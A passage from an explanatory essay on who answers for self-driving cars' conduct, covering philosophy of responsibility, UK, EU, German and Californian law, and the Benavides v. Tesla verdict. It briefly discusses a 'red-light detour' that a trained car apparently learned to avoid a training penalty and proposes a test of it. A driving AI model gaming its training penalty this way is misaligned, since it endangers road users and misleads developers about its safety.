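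Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. Insurance can compensate the cyclist even if nobody can explain the crash, and engineers don't become more careful just because their network's decisions can be explained. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control, which means designing the whole system of people and machines so that it responds to relevant human reasons and suits what people can actually do. For a developer, the active responsibility gap is probably the most useful of the four to work on, because closing it can prevent the crash.

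Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem is too much responsibility rather than too little. On his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with the driver. The driver owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

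Kiener defends this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy doesn't disappear. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today as planned has a reason to take them tomorrow. Similarly, a driver who fails to keep a child safe has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

Programmers, testers and many others may all have contributed to a self-driving car's crash that they had a duty to prevent. An injured cyclist could then have hundreds of people to question. A developer should give one person the job of answering for all of them, with access to the logs and permission to be frank. Cruise did this badly in its first meetings with regulators.

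### Agency across people and machines

Some writers attribute agency to the whole network of people and things. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry, describes systems in which people and technology share tasks and affect each other. This fits supervised driving well, because people may supervise a car less carefully as it becomes more reliable, an effect called automation complacency. A developer who studied only the software, or only the owner, would miss this effect.

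The network view is less helpful as an account of blame. A mislabelled map contributed to the Cruise dragging, but a map can't apologise or decide to be more careful. If responsibility belonged only to the network, each company in it could also blame the others. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who regards moral agency as a mixture of people and technology, avoids this problem by arguing that people become more responsible when they notice technology's influence. So a developer who knows that a smooth ride makes owners inattentive also has to guard against that inattention.

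*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents more precisely, as systems that would change their policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, an ordinary thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

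For a car, a slippery road provides a similar test, because it changes what the brakes do. A car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 16 metres. If the grip halves, it needs about 32. Three simplified cars would respond differently:

| Car | What it does when grip halves | Does the car itself adapt? | Would the car and its developers adapt together? |
|---|---|---|---|
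| A written rule starts braking 20 metres away | Still starts at 20 metres | No | Yes, if engineers rewrite the rule |
| A written planner measures grip and calculates the distance | Starts braking earlier | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed network, trained only on dry roads | Probably brakes as before | No | Yes, if engineers retrain it |

A car that follows written instructions can be more of an agent than one that learned to drive. Kenton and colleagues note that a policy produced by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training has stopped, though the training process is. A network trained on both wet and dry roads might learn to detect poor grip and adjust, which would make it more plausibly an agent itself.

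The definition also suggests an experiment on the red-light detour. Researchers could extend the simulated stop line across the oncoming lane and retrain the network. If the cars stopped using that lane at red lights, this would be good evidence that training had produced the detour because it avoided the penalty. The result wouldn't show that a trained car could work out a new detour by itself.

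If a car adapts only because people rewrite or retrain it, those people are part of the system that meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. This fits Nyholm's account of collaboration, though Kenton and colleagues do not use their definition to assign blame.

### Why the car's agency doesn't reduce the duty

Sparrow holds that the more autonomous an agent is, the less anyone else can be responsible for what it does. This is plausible for parents and their adult children, because the children choose their own goals and can answer for themselves. A car can choose a path, but it can't apologise, compensate anyone or resolve to be more careful, so if its agency relieved the developer of a duty, nobody would take over that duty.

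How the software reaches its decisions also makes little difference to a pedestrian. If two cars each have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone at a crossing, one because of a written rule and the other because of a learned habit, the person crossing has the same claim to protection from both. Developers may have to meet that claim in different ways, since engineers can inspect a rule directly but may need thousands of simulated crossings to find a habit.

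What the car's agency can affect is blame, by making some of its conduct harder to foresee.

| Case | Did the developer help cause it? | Is the developer accountable? | Is the developer blameworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's car delays emergency braking | Yes | Yes | Yes, because Uber chose the delay and supervised its operators weakly |
| A Waymo passes a school bus before the company understands the fault | Yes | Yes | If reasonable testing would have revealed the fault |
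| A Waymo passes a school bus after the company knows the cause | Yes | Yes | If keeping the cars on the road at school hours was unreasonable |
| A car does something that no reasonable test would have revealed | Yes | Yes | No, if the developer also restricted the car sensibly |

Only the last row contains anything like Matthias's gap, and even there the developer owes the injured person an explanation and help. The developer also now knows what the car can do, so it could not claim ignorance if it left the software unchanged and the same thing happened again.

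## How the law divides responsibility for a car's conduct

The law can make a developer pay an injured cyclist without deciding whether anyone at the company was morally to blame. It can also punish the developer or restrict its cars, and each of these measures may require different proof. Britain, the European Union, Germany and the United States have quite different rules.

An invented crash makes them easier to compare. A developer sends its cars an update with a new predictor. Two weeks later, one turns across a cycle lane in front of a cyclist who has priority, because the new predictor forecasts that she will slow down. She doesn't, and the car breaks her leg. Nobody at the developer wanted its cars to fail to give way to cyclists, and its tests hadn't revealed the problem.

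### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets Britain's rules for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. A Tesla whose owner has to keep watching doesn't qualify, so its owner is still an ordinary driver.

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the car still meets this test. A public register names this entity, so the cyclist could find out whom to approach without knowing which supplier wrote the new predictor. A car that travels with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator to oversee it, as the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. The operator must detect and respond to problems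 during the journey.

While an authorised car drives itself, a person in a position to take control is its "user-in-charge". In Part 2 of the Act, the UK Parliament gave this person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, with several exceptions.

| Situation | The user's position in criminal law |
|---|---|
| The car turns across the cyclist while driving itself | The user commits no offence |
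| The car asks the user to take over, and the user is still reading when the time runs out | The user answers for what happens next, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response |
| The user takes over and then drives carelessly into the cyclist | The user answers for the careless driving |
| The user is drunk or has no licence | The immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications |
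| The user sets off although the car is obviously in a dangerous state | The user commits a separate offence, with a maximum of two years in prison, five if it seriously injures someone and life if it kills |
| The user tampers with the car so that it will drive itself outside the authorised places | The user loses the immunity |

The prosecution after the Tempe crash depended on the operator's duty to watch the road. A British user-in-charge who was reading when the car hit the cyclist would have immunity for the car's driving, unless the car had asked them to take over.

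The Act doesn't make the turn an offence by the company either. But the government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation because the car committed a traffic infraction, without having to show that anyone was careless. It can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion while it investigates. These powers are strong because an authorisation can cover every car of the same type.

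A car can commit an infraction and still pass the self-driving test, which requires only "an acceptably low risk" of infractions. The government must also write safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than Waymo's benchmark, the average human crash rate. But the standard seems to apply to a car's overall record, so a car could meet it despite occasionally making a mistake that no careful driver would make.

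The Act also covers outsiders. In England and Wales, a person who illegally creates a danger on the road, for example by interfering with a traffic sign, can get up to 14 years in prison if this makes an automated car break a traffic rule and kill or seriously injure someone.

The cyclist would claim compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under the Act, the car's insurer pays for injuries the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The cyclist doesn't have to prove a software fault.

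Little of the 2024 scheme is operating yet. In June 2026, the official text still marked Part 1, which covers authorisation, as prospective. The government can't authorise any car until its safety principles take effect, and nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised car. Carrilho reported in September 2026 that the government was aiming to implement the scheme fully in 2027.

### The European Union's rules on defective software

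The European Union has concentrated on compensation. Its member states have until 9 December 2026 to align their laws with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer intended the defect or was careless.

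The directive counts software as a product. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal rules, add that software developers, including providers of AI systems, should count as manufacturers. A robotaxi company that builds a system for its own use and never sells it also counts as a manufacturer. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, so a developer couldn't escape liability just by pointing out that the car had learned the dangerous turn itself.

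Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably appeared after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. Being able to send updates is enough to count as control. In the example, the developer itself sent the new predictor, so it couldn't avoid liability by proving that the car was safe when it left the factory.

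The cyclist would still have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury. This could be difficult, because the evidence is in the developer's logs. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence she needs in a form she can understand. The court must presume that the car was defective if the developer doesn't comply, or if the car obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively hard to prove after disclosure, she needs to show only that one was likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

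The developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence is close to the philosophers' case of a car that does something no reasonable test would have revealed. The standard is objective, so it isn't enough that the developer's own engineers hadn't thought of the problem. If the car stays under the developer's control after the sale, knowledge from that period appears to count too. The defence would be hard to use for a tendency to turn in front of cyclists, because testers could have simulated that kind of turn. Member states may also remove the defence in certain circumstances.

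Which rules apply depends on when the car first reached the market. After a correction in May 2026, the new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older cars stay under the 1985 directive, which has no special rule for updates and lets a manufacturer argue that the defect arose after the car reached the market. If an older and a newer car receive the same faulty update, a person hit by the older one might therefore have a much weaker claim. A very large update might count as a "substantial modification" and bring an older car under the new rules, but a small change to a predictor may not be enough.

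The right to compensation also generally expires ten years after the car reaches the market, unless the injured person has already started proceedings. A substantial modification restarts that period. Somebody hit by an eleven-year-old car that has not been substantially modified could have no claim under the directive, even if the developer sent the faulty update the week before.

The directive leaves other national liability rules in place. German law makes a car's keeper, usually its owner or the company that runs it, liable for injuries the car causes in operation, up to certain limits and whether or not the keeper was at fault. The cyclist could therefore claim from the keeper's insurer without investigating the predictor.

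Since 2021, Germany has also required a driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it can't continue by itself. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, so they wouldn't normally be at fault for a sudden turn, but they could be at fault for approving a dangerous manoeuvre or ignoring a warning. The job resembles that of Waymo's remote assistants, but German law specifies its duties.

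### California's notices to the manufacturer

After a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, California, the police wrote that their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", Newsday reported. A state law, AB 1777, dealt with this by letting officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The DMV's Jonathan Groveman said the new rules addressed a gap in how the state handles moving violations, according to the Miami Herald.

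The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure for reporting alleged violations, which began on July 1, 2026. An officer who sees an alleged violation can tell the car's remote operator about it and leave a notice of noncompliance with the car's registration papers. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car was putting people at risk and asked for a priority review. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

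The officer doesn't need to prove that anybody intended the violation or was careless, but a notice isn't a fine. While the state was drafting its regulations, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency described the notices as a substitute for the penalties and points that human drivers get. According to Land Line, critics objected that AB 1777 doesn't specify what happens to a company after it receives a notice. Phil Ting, the legislator behind the law, argued that the notices would give the DMV enough data to track safety and adjust permits.

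This could work if officers issue the notices regularly. San Francisco warned that the draft form raised many questions for police, and asked that notices be as easy to issue as ordinary tickets. It also wanted the DMV to receive citations from automated cameras. Austin's school bus cameras show how useful such recordings can be. It is unclear how often police have used the notices. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) described the system in November 2026 but didn't give the number of notices issued.

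She did report that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in roughly the first half of 2026. Its fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. The fleet was growing, so the figures don't show that each car parked worse, but they suggest that small fines did little to change the company's behaviour. Waymo pays the tickets and says it is working on its parking.

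The DMV has more influence through permits, which let it limit a company's fleet size, service area, speeds and operating conditions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV has already barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Since July, local officials have also been able to order companies to clear their cars from an emergency area within two minutes. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a rule that would penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. So California is adding fines for at least some conduct, apparently regardless of what the developer intended.

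If the car in the example were a driverless taxi, a police officer who saw it turn across the cyclist could send the developer a notice marked for priority review. If it were a Tesla supervised by its owner, the officer would ticket the owner. Neither the notice nor the ticket would pay for the cyclist's treatment, so she would have to make a civil claim.

The federal government can require a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect, whether or not the company chose the behaviour. Tesla's deliberate rolling stops and Waymo's unintended school bus violations both led to recalls. A recall of the new predictor would protect other cyclists but wouldn't compensate this cyclist.

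### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida shows how an American civil court can divide responsibility between a developer and a driver. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, in Key Largo. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal reported. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

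McGee settled with the claimants before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. According to CBT News, Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The compensation covers only Tesla's 33 percent share of the losses.

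| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full losses | about $59 million | $70 million | about $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 percent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | Share of $200 million | Share of $200 million | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

This total is usually rounded to $243 million. More than four-fifths of it is punitive damages, which the jury didn't reduce to a third. Punitive damages concern how badly Tesla itself behaved, and in Florida they require intentional misconduct or gross negligence, neither of which is needed for compensation. If the jury had awarded only compensation, Tesla would have owed about $43 million.

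Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation's lawyer argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the driver's larger share of the blame doesn't seem to settle whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment, since a company could be grossly negligent and still contribute less to a crash than a driver who wasn't looking.

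Business groups have made a broader objection. In a brief described in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the Chamber and trade groups for insurers and internet companies urged the court not to expand product liability into a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". They have a point that carmakers need to know in advance which safeguards the law requires, and a jury considering one terrible crash isn't well placed to decide how cars should be designed. But if developers had to adopt only features that were already standard, a whole industry could leave out a safeguard without liability.

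The verdict concerns driver assistance, so it is a limited guide to cases involving driverless taxis, where a jury couldn't assign two-thirds of the fault to a passenger who had only entered a destination.

### One crash under six rules

The outcome for the injured cyclist depends on which rule she or the authorities use.

| Rule | Who answers for the turn | What somebody must show | Who may share the burden |
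|---|---|---|---|
| British Acts, once cars are authorised | The insurer pays, and the self-driving entity may face restrictions on its cars | For payment, that the car caused the injury while driving itself; for restrictions, that it broke a traffic rule | A user who didn't take over when asked |
| EU directive | The manufacturer pays | A defect, which a court may presume | Makers of defective components, and the cyclist if she was careless |
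| German keeper's liability | The keeper pays, usually through insurance | That the car's operation caused the injury | The manufacturer, or a careless technical supervisor |
| California notice | The manufacturer reports to the DMV | That an officer observed an alleged violation | Nobody, if the car was driverless |
| US federal recall | The manufacturer corrects the cars | A safety defect | Nobody |
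| Florida jury verdict | Each party at fault pays its share | For compensation, a defect in the car or carelessness by a person; for punitive damages, serious misconduct | A supervising owner, and anyone else at fault |

None of these rules requires proof that the developer wanted the car to take the cyclist's right of way. Only Florida's punitive damages require proof of something like blame. The philosophical worry that nobody can be held responsible for what a learning machine does therefore has little effect on compensation or repairs, though it still matters for punishment.

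### When the developer should pay, and when others should

Making the developer liable without proof of intention works best for driverless cars. The developer chose the update and the tests, has the logs, and can correct every car. It can also spread the cost of injuries over all its trips. The cyclist can do none of this and would probably never find out what each engineer had known.

Liability could make developers reluctant to improve their software, depending on which injuries they have to pay for. Suppose a fleet injures ten people a year, and an update would prevent four of those injuries but cause a new one. If the developer pays for every injury its cars cause, releasing the update means paying for seven injuries instead of ten. If it pays only for injuries caused by updates, it would pay for one instead of none, which gives it a reason not to release the update. The EU directive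 reduces this problem by covering missing safety updates as well as faulty ones. It also prevents courts from calling a product defective only because a better version came out later, so a developer can release an improvement without admitting that the old software was defective.

Liability for injuries doesn't cover dangerous driving that injures nobody. Waymo's cars passed school buses dozens of times without hitting a child, so there would have been nothing to compensate under the EU directive. Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, using permits, recalls or the British power to suspend an authorisation after a traffic infraction, but these powers are useful only if somebody records the violations.

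Owners should share responsibility when safety depends partly on what they do. An owner adds to the risk by disabling a safeguard, driving with a broken sensor, or not watching the road in a car that needs supervision. But dividing the fault can leave the victim short of money. Suppose a supervised car injures the cyclist, causing $300,000 in losses, and a Florida jury divides the fault as the jury did in *Benavides*. The developer pays $99,000 and the owner owes $201,000. If the owner has only $50,000 of insurance and no savings, the cyclist gets $149,000. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer whose defective car helped cause the injury must pay the full amount, even if the owner was also careless. It can then try to recover some of the money from the owner, if national law allows. This seems fairer to the cyclist, who didn't choose the car or its owner.

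Responsibility is harder to assign when remote staff are involved. If a remote assistant carelessly tells a car to go, their employer, usually the developer or operator, will normally have to pay damages. Under criminal law, however, the assistant could become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

A self-driving car can also worsen a crash that another road user caused. In the Cruise crash, a jury that divides fault by percentages would have to estimate how much the robotaxi and the Nissan's driver, who fled, each contributed to the woman's injuries. She might never recover the driver's share. Under a rule like the EU's, she could claim from Cruise for all the harm that its defective software helped cause, and Cruise would have to look for the driver to recover part of that money.
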